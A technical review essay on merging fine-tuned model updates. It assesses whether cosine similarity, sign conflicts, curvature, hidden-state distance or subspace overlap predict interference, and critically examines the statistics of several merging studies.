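In *Decouple and Orthogonalize*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on LoRA adapters. Their method, DO-Merging, makes a small separate change to each adapter instead of subtracting one vector from all of them. Making the adapters more orthogonal raised merged accuracy from 74.1% to 76.9% on ViT-B/32 and from 79.8% to 83.0% on ViT-L/14. Reversing the optimization to make them less orthogonal lowered accuracy significantly. But the reversal also tends to create a shared component, even with separate changes, because raising all the inner products moves every adapter toward the others.

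Other work encourages orthogonal updates during training. *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* (2026) adds a fine-tuning penalty that lowers the cosines between CLIP updates, and describes their overlap as "a key source of task interference". Some merging methods similarly reduce overlap between the singular vectors of different tasks' updates to each weight matrix.

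### When disagreement is the conflict

Other merging research treats disagreement between updates as the source of interference. *TIES-Merging* (Yadav, Tam and colleagues, 2023) focuses on weights that one update increases and another decreases. Its method, as described in *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?* (2024), first sets the smallest changes in each update to zero. For each weight, it then picks the sign with the larger total magnitude across the updates and averages only the changes that have that sign.

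The toy updates (1, 2, 2) and (2, −1, 2) have opposite signs only on the second weight, where the positive change is larger. Without its initial trimming step, TIES drops the −1 and averages the remaining values for each weight, giving (1.5, 2, 2). A plain average gives (1.5, 0.5, 2).

If interference comes from sign conflicts, similar updates should be easier to merge. When the changes to each weight are roughly jointly normal, two updates with cosine c disagree in sign on a fraction arccos(c)/π of the weights. This fraction is zero for identical updates and 50% for orthogonal ones. A cosine of 0.02 lowers it only to 49.4%, so naturally occurring differences between small cosines hardly change the amount of sign conflict.

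The two accounts are easy to mix up. Zheng and colleagues prove that orthogonality reduces conflict, defining a conflict as a weight on which two updates have opposite signs. But if two updates start with a positive cosine, making them orthogonal usually increases the number of conflicts.

Resolving sign conflicts has had mixed results. In Xiong and colleagues' comparison, TIES, which resolves these conflicts, beat task arithmetic by 3.3 points on the smaller CLIP model and 1.5 on the larger one, but was 3.1 points worse on the language model RoBERTa-Base. It was also about a point worse on Zheng and colleagues' LoRA adapters for ViT-B/32.

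### Predicting merging collapse from variance

The most ambitious test of disagreement comes from Lee, Eo and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models*. They first scale the updates to equal length. For each weight, they then take the mean of the squared changes and subtract the square of the mean change. The result is the variance of the changes across updates, which they call interference. In the toy example it is 0.25, 2.25 and 0 for the three weights, and the highest value belongs to the weight with the sign conflict. If I is the average variance over the merged weights, K the number of updates and c the coefficient on their average, the score is

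c √(I/K)

Lee and colleagues computed the score for 22 merges from four language model families. They called a merge destructive if its average over six benchmarks fell more than 10 points below the base model's, or if its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, exceeded 100. Seven merges were destructive, and the other 15 were harmless, meaning they stayed within a point of the base model or beat it. With a threshold of 0.0019, which they chose after the first nine merges, the score flagged five of the seven destructive merges and none of the harmless ones.

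They also predicted the outcomes of 14 merges before evaluating them, and 12 predictions were correct. Always predicting "harmless" would have been correct nine times. The score correctly flagged three of the five destructive merges. Two of those three included the Coder specialist from Qwen2.5-7B, which was also in one of the merges used to set the threshold, so they were not entirely new cases.

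The third is more convincing. The researchers trained one specialist on Japanese web text and another on biomedical abstracts. After a billion tokens each, the score predicted a harmless merge, and the merged model got 55.4, compared with 56.1 for the base model. They then trained both for about another billion tokens at five times the learning rate. Each specialist improved in its own domain, but the score now predicted collapse, and the merged model fell to 35.8.

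However, the score's success may have little to do with disagreement. For two updates of equal length ℓ, the total variance is

ℓ² (1 − cos)/2

Increasing the cosine from 0 to 0.26 lowers the score by only 14%, but scores in the study varied by a factor of more than a thousand. Most of that variation must come from the size of the updates.

Lee and colleagues' own comparison supports this. They report each statistic's AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen destructive merge scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, where 0.5 means no information. The variance score had an AUC of 0.98. The updates' total squared size and the squared size of their average, the part that survives merging, each had an AUC of 1.00. A measure of disagreement that ignored size had an AUC of 0.08, so the updates in destructive merges usually agreed more than those in harmless ones.

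That last figure is consistent with the view that similar updates interfere, but the number and size of the updates could also explain it. This measure of disagreement tends to rise with the number of updates, and all seven destructive merges had only two, while some harmless ones had up to eight. The destructive merges also tended to involve much larger updates.

Merging very similar updates can either hurt or improve performance, as two pairs show. The merge of Qwen2.5-7B's Coder with its instruction-tuned version fell to 39.3 from the base model's 68.1, a collapse the score failed to flag. The merge of Tulu-3 with its own DPO variant, which the score correctly did not flag, reached 64.5 against the base model's 59.3. In both cases the variance is so low for updates of that size that the two updates must be nearly identical, with a cosine close to 1.

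Overshoot can't explain the first case, because at the default coefficient of 0.5 on the average, the merged model moved only about half as far from the base model as either specialist. But the merges changed only the MLP matrices and left the attention matrices at their base values, so the damage may have come from using a specialist's MLP weights without its attention weights.

### Whether small cosines can rank pairs

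Experiments by Xiong and colleagues and by Zheng and colleagues show that a large shared component can ruin a merge. They don't show that a pair of updates with a cosine of 0.03 will merge worse than a pair with 0.02. Only a comparison of many natural pairs can test that, and several such comparisons have found that orthogonality predicts little.

The size of a merged update can easily matter more than the similarity of the updates that went into it. Lee and colleagues averaged the updates of Qwen2.5-7B's Math and Coder specialists, which had an average cosine of 0.26, and scaled the result by several coefficients. The base model scored 68.0. The merged model scored 63.4 with a coefficient of 0.3, 49.5 with 0.5, 35.1 with 0.7 and 28.8 with 1, although the cosine between the specialists' updates was the same each time. Even with a coefficient of 1, the merged model moved exactly as far along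 any shared component as each specialist had, so overshooting didn't cause this collapse either.

A bound from Zeng, He and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Model Editing with Task Vector Bases*, gives size a similar role. If the coefficients are nonnegative and add up to 1, the merged model's loss on a task exceeds the single-task model's by at most

LC(1 + ε)

Here L measures the curvature of the loss near the single-task model, C is an upper limit on the squared length of the updates, and ε is the largest absolute cosine between any two updates. Increasing ε from 0 to 0.03 raises the bound by 3%, while doubling the length of the updates quadruples it. The actual loss may not follow the bound, but the bound gives no reason to expect small cosines to matter much.

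Related tasks may combine well. *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (2025) notes that early experiments on task arithmetic mostly covered nearly orthogonal tasks, and finds that results change considerably with the correlation between tasks. According to Zeng and colleagues' summary of its theory, adding updates in a simple one-layer transformer provably works when tasks are unrelated or aligned.

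Overshoot is real interference, however the shared component arose, and it is also an interaction in the four-model sense. If the loss along s is k(x − 1)², it is k for the base model (x = 0), zero with either update alone (x = 1) and k with both at full strength (x = 2), so the interaction is k − 0 − 0 + k = 2k. Harm can also occur without an artificial component. When Xiong and colleagues lowered the cosines between ordinary CLIP updates, accuracy after merging rose by 6.1 points on the smaller model and 3.0 on the larger one.

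But this argument supports a claim about merging many updates. With two, the merged model overshoots along s only if λ is above 0.5, and under the parabola it does worse than the base along s only if λ is above 1. As with the Wikipedia adapters, a component common to every update also doesn't distinguish any pair from the others.

An obvious way to reduce interference in large merges is to keep the component that similar updates share from adding up. Zeng and colleagues group similar updates and merge each group into one update before combining the groups. If they average within each group, the component its members share is counted once in the final merge instead of once per update.

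## The case that weight-space similarity does not predict interference

The overshoot argument concerns merges of many updates that share a component. For just two updates, the second view holds that the angle between them is a poor guide to whether one will damage the behavior that the other trained. The mathematical part of the case is that cosine similarity compares two lists of numbers without accounting for the network that turns those numbers into behavior.

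### Three small examples

Orthogonal updates can interact when weights multiply each other. In an extreme case, a model outputs f = w₁w₂ and both weights start at zero. Neither the update (1, 0) nor the update (0, 1) changes the output alone, but applying both makes it 1, so the merged model's entire output comes from the interaction. Something similar could happen in a real network if one update made an early layer detect a new pattern and the other made a later layer respond to it. The updates would be orthogonal because they change different weights, but neither would have much effect without the other.

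Two identical updates have a cosine similarity of 1, but they don't interact if the model's output is linear in the weights. Adding the second update can still do harm if one was enough, so this example applies to interaction but not to interference.

In the third example, the cosine changes while the behavior stays the same. The output is f = ab, the starting weights are (1, 1), and the updates are (1, 1) and (1, −1). Doubling every value of a and halving every value of b leaves the product unchanged, so the starting model, the model with each update alone, and the model with both updates all compute what they did before.

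| Scale of the weights | Base | With A | With B | With both | Interaction | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 × 1 = 1 | 2 × 2 = 4 | 2 × 0 = 0 | 3 × 1 = 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Rescaled | 2 × ½ = 1 | 4 × 1 = 4 | 4 × 0 = 0 | 6 × ½ = 3 | 0 | 0.88 |

Many real networks allow this kind of rescaling. If a unit outputs its input when positive and zero otherwise, doubling its incoming weights and halving its outgoing weights leaves the network's function unchanged. In practice, all the fine-tuning runs start from the same base, which fixes the scale, and training from a rescaled base would produce somewhat different updates. But the cosine depends on the scale of each unit in the base, which is largely an accident of the base's original training.

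### Curvature and the cost of adding an update

A more general argument applies to trained networks. Suppose fine-tuning on behavior A has brought the model to θ_A = θ_base + τ_A, close to a minimum of A's loss L_A. The slope of the loss there is about zero, so the cost of adding τ_B at full strength comes mainly from the curvature:

L_A(θ_A + τ_B) − L_A(θ_A) ≈ ½ τ_Bᵀ H_A τ_B

H_A is the matrix of second derivatives of A's loss at θ_A, which describes how sharply the loss rises in each direction. The angle between τ_A and τ_B does not appear in this formula.

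In *Interference Bounds and Merge-Aware Training Dynamics for Composable Fine-Tuned Models*, Moayedikia (2026) derives this result and constructs pairs of updates for which the angle is misleading. Suppose A's loss has a curvature of 0.1 along τ_A and 10 at right angles to it, and τ_B has length 1. Adding τ_B raises A's loss by 0.05 if τ_B points the same way as τ_A, and by 5 if it is orthogonal. Swapping the two curvatures reverses the result. Moayedikia concludes that orthogonality is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good merge.

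The angle does matter when the merging coefficient λ is not 1. Take the simplest case, in which the curvature h is the same in every direction, all K updates have length ℓ and every pair has cosine c. Expanding the squared distance between the merged model and θ_A gives the cost to behavior A:

½hℓ² [(1 − λ)² + (K − 1)λ² + (K − 1)λ(Kλ − 2)c]

The cosine's effect on the harm has the same sign as Kλ − 2. With two updates, similarity reduces the harm if λ is below 1 and increases it if λ is above 1. With eight updates, the threshold is 0.25, just below the 0.3 at which Xiong and colleagues' search for λ starts. With plain averaging, where λ = 1/K, similarity always helps. So even if curvature were equal in all directions, the cosine alone would not show whether similarity helps or hurts the merge. Small cosines would also matter little. When two updates are averaged, raising their cosine from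 0 to 0.03 reduces the harm by 3%.

Similarity can also help if training stops short of the minimum of A's loss. Suppose the developer fine-tunes with a penalty of (μ/2)‖θ − θ_base‖², which pulls the weights toward the base. Where training settles, the slope of A's own loss is −μτ_A, so adding τ_B changes that loss by −μ(τ_A · τ_B), ignoring curvature. This slope term lowers the loss when the inner product is positive. Moayedikia compared this kind of slope term with the curvature term in logistic regression, a simple classification model for which he could compute both exactly, using a penalty weighted by the base model's curvature. The curvature term was larger when the penalty was weak, but at the strongest penalty the slope term was more than 200 times larger than the curvature term.

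The curvature formula is an approximation. In 40 logistic-regression merges, its median error was 3% when Moayedikia added the second update at a tenth of its strength and 22% at full strength. Nobody can compute the full H_A for a language model with billions of weights. One substitute is the running average of squared gradients that Adam, a common training algorithm, keeps for each weight. *Harnessing Optimization Dynamics for Curvature-Informed Model Merging* (2025) proposes scoring each weight's change by multiplying its square by this average, and keeping only the highest-scoring changes before a merge.

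This substitute predicted harm poorly, however. Moayedikia fine-tuned BERT-base, an older language model, on four tasks and merged five pairs with four methods at two strengths, each with three random seeds. The curvature estimate had a rank correlation of 0.30 with the increase in loss, compared with 0.39 for the squared distance between the merged and single-task models, which uses no curvature. Much of the 0.30 came from the difference between the two strengths. Among merges at the same strength, the correlation was 0.16 at half strength and 0.04 at full strength. Adam's averages may approximate H_A too crudely, or the quadratic approximation may itself fail at this scale. In 73 of the 240 evaluations, the merged model had a lower loss than the single-task model, which the formula does not allow if the single-task model is at a true minimum.

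Moayedikia did not test cosine similarity as a separate predictor, so the BERT result does not support using it. The result does show that having a good mathematical reason to distrust cosine similarity does not guarantee a better measure.

### Four similarity measures on 28 pairs

In *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse*, Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether similarity predicts merging loss, the percentage of a single-task model's score that disappears after merging. They picked 64 LoRA adapters for Mistral-7B at random from the public Lots-of-LoRAs collection and merged them in 25 groups of eight. They also fine-tuned eight language models, the largest with 14 billion parameters, on eight tasks from GLUE, a language-understanding benchmark.

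After merging, the worst-affected task lost more than 30% in about two thirds of the adapter groups, and only one group stayed within 10% of the original models. On GLUE, the size of the loss depended heavily on the task (p ≈ 2 × 10⁻³⁶) but not detectably on the merging method (p = 0.58). However, DARE, a method that deletes a random part of each update and scales up the rest, lost more than the other methods on every Llama and Qwen model.

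To see what might predict the losses, Cao and colleagues merged all 28 pairs of the GLUE updates to Qwen2.5-3B, using five methods. They calculated four measures of conflict for each pair:

- the total difference between the two updates, weight by weight, divided by the sum of their magnitudes
- the share of weights on which the updates have different signs
- the same ratio as in the first measure, but counting only the differences on weights where the signs conflict
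- the average cosine similarity

They also measured the distance between the two single-task models' hidden states, the vectors that a layer outputs. They ran both models on 40 inputs, five from each task, and compared the last layer's hidden states. They then converted the distances to similarities, with 1 for the closest pair of models and 0 for the most distant.

Cao and colleagues report p-values but not the correlations. The last column below gives the size of each correlation, calculated from its p-value by assuming the usual two-sided test on 28 independent pairs. The p-values don't show whether the correlations were positive or negative.

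| Measure | p-values across the five merging methods | Implied size of correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in magnitude | 0.085 to 0.834 | 0.04 to 0.33 |
| Share of conflicting signs | 0.379 to 0.882 | 0.03 to 0.17 |
| Difference where signs conflict | 0.156 to 0.979 | 0.01 to 0.28 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.262 to 0.635 | 0.09 to 0.22 |
| Hidden-state similarity | 0.001 to 0.145 | 0.28 to 0.59 |

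None of the four weight measures reached significance with any merging method, while hidden-state similarity did with every method except DARE. Cao and colleagues conclude that incompatible representations cause collapse and that conflicts between weights contribute little to it.

The evidence against cosine similarity is weaker than that conclusion suggests. With 28 pairs, a correlation has to reach about 0.37 to be significant at the 5% level. An observed correlation of 0.2 is consistent with a true one anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.5, and Cao and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out a correlation. The sample is also too small to clearly establish that hidden states predict better, because correlations of 0.2 and 0.55 are not far enough apart.

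The pairs are also not independent, and one task could be producing much of the correlation by itself, as the invented behavior F did. That task is WNLI, which involves identifying what a pronoun refers to. Its average hidden-state similarity with the other seven tasks is 0.20, while the average for pairs without WNLI is 0.64. Its accuracy also falls the most when all eight updates are merged. With simple averaging, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy falls from 73.2% to 38.0% on WNLI, but only from 95.4% to 93.7% on sentiment classification. A Mantel test, or a repeat of the analysis without WNLI, would show how much of the hidden-state result depends on this task.

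WNLI's losses also look odd because averaging leaves the 14-billion-parameter model at 12.7%, while guessing would score about 50% on a task with two possible answers. The model must be choosing the wrong answer systematically, since one that had forgotten the task would do better.

Cao and colleagues also tested hidden-state similarity on larger merges. They gave each task a difficulty score, the reciprocal of its average similarity to the other tasks in its group. In four groups of eight tasks, this score correlated with the smallest loss that any merging method achieved on each task (p = 0.001 to 0.029). In one group, a task lost 70.8% when the group was merged with TIES. They made two new groups by replacing it with tasks that had better scores, and the worst losses in these groups were 17.8% and 19.1%. But replacing the worst task with a random one would usually improve the worst result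 too, so a fair comparison would include random replacements.

All four weight measures also leave out the size of the updates, since doubling both updates changes none of the measures. The results therefore apply only to similarity, not to everything a developer could compute from weights. Lee and colleagues' variance score, which includes size, flagged most of their destructive merges, but their measures of sign conflict had the opposite relationship to destructive merging from the one expected.

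### A bound on merging from hidden states

Cao and colleagues offer a theoretical explanation for why hidden states might matter. Let Δ be the largest distance between the hidden states of any two single-task models, measured as a root mean square over inputs. No merged model can be close to both of those two models. By the triangle inequality, it must be at least Δ/2 away from one of them, so its mean squared distance from that model is at least

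Δ²/4

This holds for any merging method. Cao and colleagues also argue that some weighted average of the models has a mean squared distance of at most

Δ² × d / (2(d + 1))

from every single-task model, where d is the number of dimensions in the hidden state. For large d this is about Δ²/2. (Their introduction gives this second figure as the minimum possible distortion, but in the theorem it is an upper limit on the distortion of the best merge.)

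The upper limit relies on linear mode connectivity, the assumption that every weighted average of the fine-tuned models has the same low training loss as the models themselves. Cao and colleagues infer from this that averaging the weights also averages the hidden states, but hidden states could move along a curve while the loss stays low. The assumption also fits badly with the collapse they want to explain, since no merge would collapse if every average had a low loss on every task.

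The lower limit is sound, but it may not predict accuracy well, because it counts differences on all inputs. A merged model needs to behave like the WNLI model only on WNLI questions. If two models have very different hidden states on inputs that neither was trained for, Δ can be large even when merging them would preserve both skills.

The bound is closer to the curvature argument than it looks. If hidden states did change linearly with the weights, the squared distance between those of two models would be

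(τ_A − τ_B)ᵀ M (τ_A − τ_B)

where the matrix M describes how strongly each combination of weights moves the hidden states on the chosen inputs. This has the same form as the curvature cost, with M in place of H_A. Hidden-state distance would then be a distance between weights after all, but one that uses data to determine which changes count.

### Removing the overlap

If overlap between updates causes interference, removing it should improve merges. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Rethinking Inter-LoRA Orthogonality in Adapter Merging* with SDXL, a text-to-image model. They trained a LoRA adapter for each of 30 visual concepts and merged each of the 435 possible pairs in three ways. The first was direct addition. In the second, they kept a random half of the numbers in each adapter's output and doubled them to preserve the average size. The third did the same, except that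 one adapter kept the half that the other dropped. Since the two outputs were never nonzero in the same place, their inner product was always zero.

The second method is a control. It drops as much of each output as the third method does but leaves the average inner product between the two outputs unchanged, so any difference between the results of the second and third methods should come from orthogonality.

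Zhang and colleagues generated four images per pair with each method, starting from the same random noise. Five people judged which of two images better represented both concepts. They preferred the orthogonal version to the control in 52.7% of cases. They preferred direct addition to the orthogonal version in 81.3% of cases, probably because dropping half of each output made the images worse. On one automatic measure of image quality, direct addition scored 62.8, the orthogonal version 59.7 and the control 59.6.

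Zhang and colleagues describe orthogonality as having no tangible benefit. The 52.7% result from 1,740 comparisons is slightly more than two standard errors above an even split, so there may be a small benefit, though this is less certain because the four images from each pair are not independent. The experiment still contradicts the idea that orthogonal outputs are enough to keep two concepts separate. It is a limited test of weight similarity because it made the outputs orthogonal rather than the weights. Also, if the adapters' outputs were already nearly orthogonal, there was little overlap to remove.

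Xiong and colleagues did improve CLIP merges by lowering the cosine similarity between updates. But they merged eight updates at a time, so a component shared by those updates could build up, while the image merges combined only two.

In *PermDoRA*, Sivaramakrishnan, Kombaiah Seetha and colleagues (2026) trained separate language-model adapters for topics such as art and history in SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions. They merged two or three adapters at a time, either by averaging the updates or by averaging their directions and lengths separately. The second rule was meant to respect the geometry of the updates better, but the results were practically identical. For pairs of adapters, Llama-3.1-8B answered 0.53% of questions correctly under both rules, and Mistral-7B answered 1.24% and 1.23%.

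These scores are too low to show much. Without any topic adapter, the Llama model scored about 0.7% on the three topics for which Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues report a baseline, and the adapters for those topics raised this to an average of 12.4%. The merged models had lost essentially everything, so no difference between the rules could have appeared. (Another of their comparisons puts the average gain from a single SimpleQA adapter at only 1.1 points, which leaves it unclear how much there was to lose.)

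The comparison also provides little evidence about orthogonality. Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues attribute the identical results to updates that are "nearly collinear", but the average cosines were 0.147 for Llama and 0.097 for Mistral, which correspond to angles of about 82 and 84 degrees. Two updates of equal length give the same merged direction under both rules, whatever the angle between them. It would have been more relevant to test whether pairs of topics with higher cosines merged worse. The researchers instead plotted the cosine against the difference between the two rules, which was close to zero almost everywhere.

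*No Task Left Behind* (2025) reports that the cosine between a task's update and the merged update does not correlate with the share of the fine-tuning gain that the merged model keeps on that task. This is different from the cosine between two tasks' updates. If all the updates are orthogonal, an update's cosine with their sum depends only on its length relative to the others. The result therefore bears more on relative length than on similarity between tasks.

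### Merging public checkpoints

More indirect evidence comes from merging models that were not designed to be combined. In *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025) took four Llama and Qwen models and 12 publicly available fine-tuned versions of each. They merged random subsets with six methods and scored the results on 16 general benchmarks. The table shows the change in average accuracy relative to the base model when they merged all 12 versions.

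| Method | What it does about interference | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Task arithmetic | Nothing | +1.02 |
| TIES | Removes changes with conflicting signs | +0.13 |
| Model Stock | Stays closer to the base when the updates are less aligned | +0.13 |
| TSV-Merge | Makes the updates' main directions orthogonal | −2.36 |
| Iso-C | Gives all directions of the merged update equal strength | −5.36 |

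The sixth method, Subspace Boosting, strengthens the weaker directions of an update merged by another method. Applied to task arithmetic, it gave +1.07, almost the same as task arithmetic alone.

The methods that remove overlap and sign conflicts did not beat plain addition, which suggests that neither was the main obstacle to merging. But these methods also change how far the weights move from the base model. TSV-Merge and Iso-C often moved them a distance of 100 to 300 or more, compared with less than about 50 for the other methods, and Hitit and colleagues think this explains the drop in accuracy. For TIES, Hitit and colleagues kept only the largest 10% of each update's changes and scaled the merged result by 0.1, so it could do little to improve or damage the model.

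The benchmarks also measured general ability, not whether each model's trained behavior survived. At most, the study suggests that reducing overlap is not a reliable way to improve a merge. It does not estimate how well the cosine similarity between two updates predicts their interference.

### Whether a real relationship could be hidden

Defenders of cosine similarity can reply that a relationship would be hard to see in these studies. Updates for different tasks usually have cosines close to zero, as *DivMerge* (2025) found for seven of the eight GLUE tasks that Cao and colleagues used. If all the cosines are nearly the same, even a strong effect of similarity will produce a weak correlation.

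Suppose each increase of 0.01 in the cosine similarity between two updates lowers accuracy by one point, and other factors make the accuracy drop vary with a standard deviation of 10 points. If the cosines have a standard deviation of 0.01, their correlation with the accuracy drop is only about 0.10, and researchers would need nearly 800 independent pairs for an 80% chance of detecting it. If the cosines had a standard deviation of 0.2, the same effect would produce a correlation of about 0.89.

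Noise in the measured losses has a similar effect. WNLI's validation set contains only 71 questions, so a single accuracy figure has a standard error of up to 6 points. If half the variance in the measured losses were noise, a true correlation of 0.5 would appear as 0.35, just too small to be significant with 28 pairs. But noise cannot fully explain Cao and colleagues' results, since hidden-state similarity had correlations of 0.5 or more with the same losses under four of the five methods. The losses varied enough for a correlation to be detectable, even if WNLI accounts for much of the one found.

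The better reply is that cosines between ordinary pairs of updates fall in a narrow range. This would explain why Cao and colleagues found no significant correlation among such pairs, even though Xiong and colleagues could ruin a merge by artificially raising the cosines. McClendon calls Xiong and colleagues' result "direct causal evidence" and cites it as a reason to think the near-zero cosines between his own specialists are harmless. *DivMerge* also treats low cosines as a sign that tasks will merge well.

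High cosines can ruin a merge, but it does not follow that low ones make it safe. Altaf's random update was nearly orthogonal to the real one and still did severe damage. According to the curvature argument, this can happen because the loss may rise steeply in a direction orthogonal to an update.

The reply also does little to help anyone screen pairs by cosine. If ordinary pairs all have cosines close to zero, the cosine cannot rank them well, even if similarity does cause interference. An unusually high cosine might still be worth checking, because it could indicate a large shared component that would build up in a merge of many updates.

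A better test would include both closely related and unrelated behaviors, so that the cosines varied more, and would hold the update lengths and the merging coefficient constant. It would also need many more than eight behaviors. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues come closer to this with 190 pairs from 20 tasks, and several of their 28 measures compare the main directions of each weight matrix separately.

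## The case for comparing subspaces

Cosine similarity treats an update as one long list of numbers, although most of those numbers are entries in matrices that turn a layer's inputs into its outputs. The third view is that cosine similarity predicts so little because it ignores this structure, and that comparing subspaces would work better.

### What an update reads and writes

Singular value decomposition splits the update to a weight matrix into a sum of simple pieces:

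ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

The right singular vectors v₁, v₂ and so on have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, as are the left singular vectors u₁, u₂ and so on. The singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on give the strength of each piece, from strongest to weakest. When the layer receives an input x, the update changes its output by

ΔW x = σ₁(v₁ · x)u₁ + σ₂(v₂ · x)u₂ + …

The right singular vectors are therefore the input directions that the update responds to, and the left ones are the directions along which it changes the output. A few strong pieces usually produce most of the update's effect. *Task Singular Vectors* (Gargiulo, Crisostomi and colleagues, 2024) took CLIP models fine-tuned on 20 image tasks and kept only the strongest 3% of the pieces in each matrix. Average accuracy fell by 1.5%.

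Suppose update A is u₁vᵀ and update B is u₂vᵀ, with u₁ and u₂ at right angles. Their inner product is (u₁ · u₂)(v · v) = 0, so their cosine is zero, yet both respond to the same input direction v. If v · x = 3, A adds 3u₁ to the output and B adds 3u₂. Suppose a later unit sums the coefficients of u₁ and u₂, subtracts 4, and outputs the result, or zero if the result is negative. It outputs zero with either update alone and 2 with both, so the interaction is 2.

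In general, the inner product of two updates to the same matrix is the sum, over every pair of pieces, of

σ_j σ′_k (u_j · u′_k)(v_j · v′_k)

where the primes mark the second update. A pair of pieces contributes nothing if either the inputs or the outputs are orthogonal, and positive and negative terms can cancel.

The input side of an update matters in particular because it can be enough to rule out interference. Suppose that, in every layer, update A gives zero for all the hidden states that arise when the model with B processes B's examples. Adding A then leaves the first layer's output unchanged on those examples, so the second layer receives the same input as before, and so on through the network. A therefore cannot interfere with B on those examples, whatever output directions it writes to.

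B's update roughly indicates what those hidden states are. In plain gradient descent, each training example changes a weight matrix by a multiple of gxᵀ, where x is the layer's input and g is the gradient at its output. The input directions of B's update are therefore combinations of inputs the layer received during training.

### How much real updates overlap

To measure overlap on the input side, put the r strongest input directions of each update into the columns of two matrices, V_A and V_B. The subspace overlap is

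‖V_AᵀV_B‖² / r

where the double bars, squared, stand for the sum of the squared entries. It is 1 if the two subspaces coincide and 0 if they are orthogonal. For random subspaces it averages r/n, where n is the number of inputs to the layer. For u₁vᵀ and u₂vᵀ it is 1, although their cosine is 0.

Xia (2026), in *Joint Null-Space Projection for Data-Free Model Merging*, computed both measures for CLIP ViT-B/16 models fine-tuned on the usual eight image tasks. Averaged over 53 weight matrices and all 28 pairs of tasks, the cosine was 0.083 and the overlap of the top 16 input directions was 0.179, compared with an expected 0.018 for random subspaces. Even the least similar pairs, such as handwritten digits (MNIST) and scenes (SUN397), had an overlap of 0.130.

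The two numbers are on different scales, so they don't show that cosine missed a large overlap. The cosine between two random 768-by-768 matrices has a standard deviation of about 0.0013, so 0.083 is also far above chance. The two measures also rank the pairs similarly, with a correlation of 0.84. The same four pairs have the highest values on both: MNIST with SVHN, GTSRB with SVHN, EuroSAT with RESISC45, and MNIST with GTSRB. Without them, Xia's figures still give a correlation of about 0.78.

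The remaining 24 cosines lie between 0.067 and 0.084. This suggests that all eight updates share a component, and that updates for related tasks share something more. The subspace measure separates some pairs that cosine barely distinguishes. Textures and scenes have an overlap of 0.206 and a cosine of 0.078, while satellite images and cars (EuroSAT and Cars) have an overlap of 0.144 and a cosine of 0.068.

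The random baseline of 0.018 is also too easy to beat, as is the baseline of random directions for cosine similarity. Two updates could overlap by far more than 0.018 just because both tasks use images.

### Two measures of alignment

Gargiulo and colleagues measure overlap on both sides at once. They place the left singular vectors of all the tasks' updates side by side in a matrix U and the right ones in V, and put the singular values on the diagonal of Σ. Their measure, Singular Task Interference, is

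‖(UᵀU − I) Σ (VᵀV − I)‖₁

where I is the identity matrix and the bars stand for the sum of the absolute values of the entries. If every task's directions are orthogonal to every other task's, UᵀU and VᵀV both equal I and the measure is zero.

This measure does not solve the problem with u₁vᵀ and u₂vᵀ. For two updates with one piece each, it equals

|u_A · u_B| × |v_A · v_B| × (σ_A + σ_B)

which is the absolute value of their cosine multiplied by their combined strength. It is zero whenever the outputs are orthogonal, even if both updates read the same input. With many pieces it can differ from cosine, because overlaps with opposite signs cancel less.

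Gargiulo and colleagues compared this score under task arithmetic and their own method, TSV-Merge, for sets of 8, 14 and 20 tasks. TSV-Merge had less interference and higher accuracy each time. With eight tasks on ViT-B/32, it kept 92.3% of the single-task models' accuracy, while task arithmetic kept 76.5%. But TSV-Merge lowers the score by design, because it makes the tasks' directions orthogonal. The comparison is also between methods, so it does not show that pairs of tasks with a higher score merge worse.

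*No Task Left Behind* introduces the Subspace Alignment Ratio, which looks only at the output side. It is the share of one update's length that lies in the k main output directions of another:

SAR = ‖Π_k ΔW_A‖ / ‖ΔW_A‖

Here Π_k projects onto the top k left singular vectors of the other update, and k is the number of singular components needed to reproduce the merged update to within 5%. Across eight CLIP tasks, this ratio, computed for each task's update and the merged update, had a correlation of 0.88 with the share of the fine-tuning gain that task arithmetic preserved. The cosine between the same updates showed no clear correlation with that share.

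This is the best result for the subspace view, but it rests on eight points, and a 95% interval runs from about 0.46 to 0.98. It also compares each task with the whole merge rather than with another task. A third possibility is that the ratio reflects how concentrated each update is. On the same eight tasks, Xia found a correlation of 0.85 between a task's accuracy after merging and the share of its update that lay in its own 16 strongest directions. (Those accuracies do not adjust for how hard each task is, so task difficulty may explain part of the correlation.)

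*No Task Left Behind* offers a second piece of evidence. Its merging method, Iso-C, adds the updates and then sets all the singular values of the sum to their average. As the singular values move toward that average, both alignment and accuracy rise. But alignment would have risen whether or not accuracy did. Iso-C leaves the singular vectors unchanged, so flattening the singular values only increases k, and an update always has at least as much of its length in a larger set of directions.

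### A test on 190 pairs

Zhou and colleagues ran the most thorough test of whether similarity predicts how well a pair will merge. They used two CLIP models, ViT-B/16 and ViT-B/32. For each of the 190 pairs among their 20 image tasks, they divided each task's accuracy after merging by its single-task accuracy, then averaged the two ratios to score the pair.

Their 28 measures fall into five groups. Five measures, including cosine and distance, compare whole updates. Seven describe how close the two updates come to lying along a single direction, and six compare singular vectors or singular values. Four compare hidden states, and six compare gradients of the loss. The researchers used ten examples per task for these last two groups.

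They then looked for the weighted sum of the measures that correlated best with the scores, using a penalty that pushed most weights toward zero. They tested it by leaving out one task at a time, fitting the weights on 171 pairs and holding out the other 19. The table gives the average correlation on held-out pairs, followed by the correlations of three single measures over all 190 pairs.

| Merging method | All 28 measures, ViT-B/16 | All 28 measures, ViT-B/32 | Cosine alone, ViT-B/16 | Overlap of 10 strongest input directions, ViT-B/16 | Overlap of 10 weakest input directions, ViT-B/16 |
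|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task arithmetic | 0.445 | 0.619 | 0.015 | 0.062 | 0.211 |
| Weight averaging | 0.589 | 0.699 | 0.030 | −0.051 | 0.009 |
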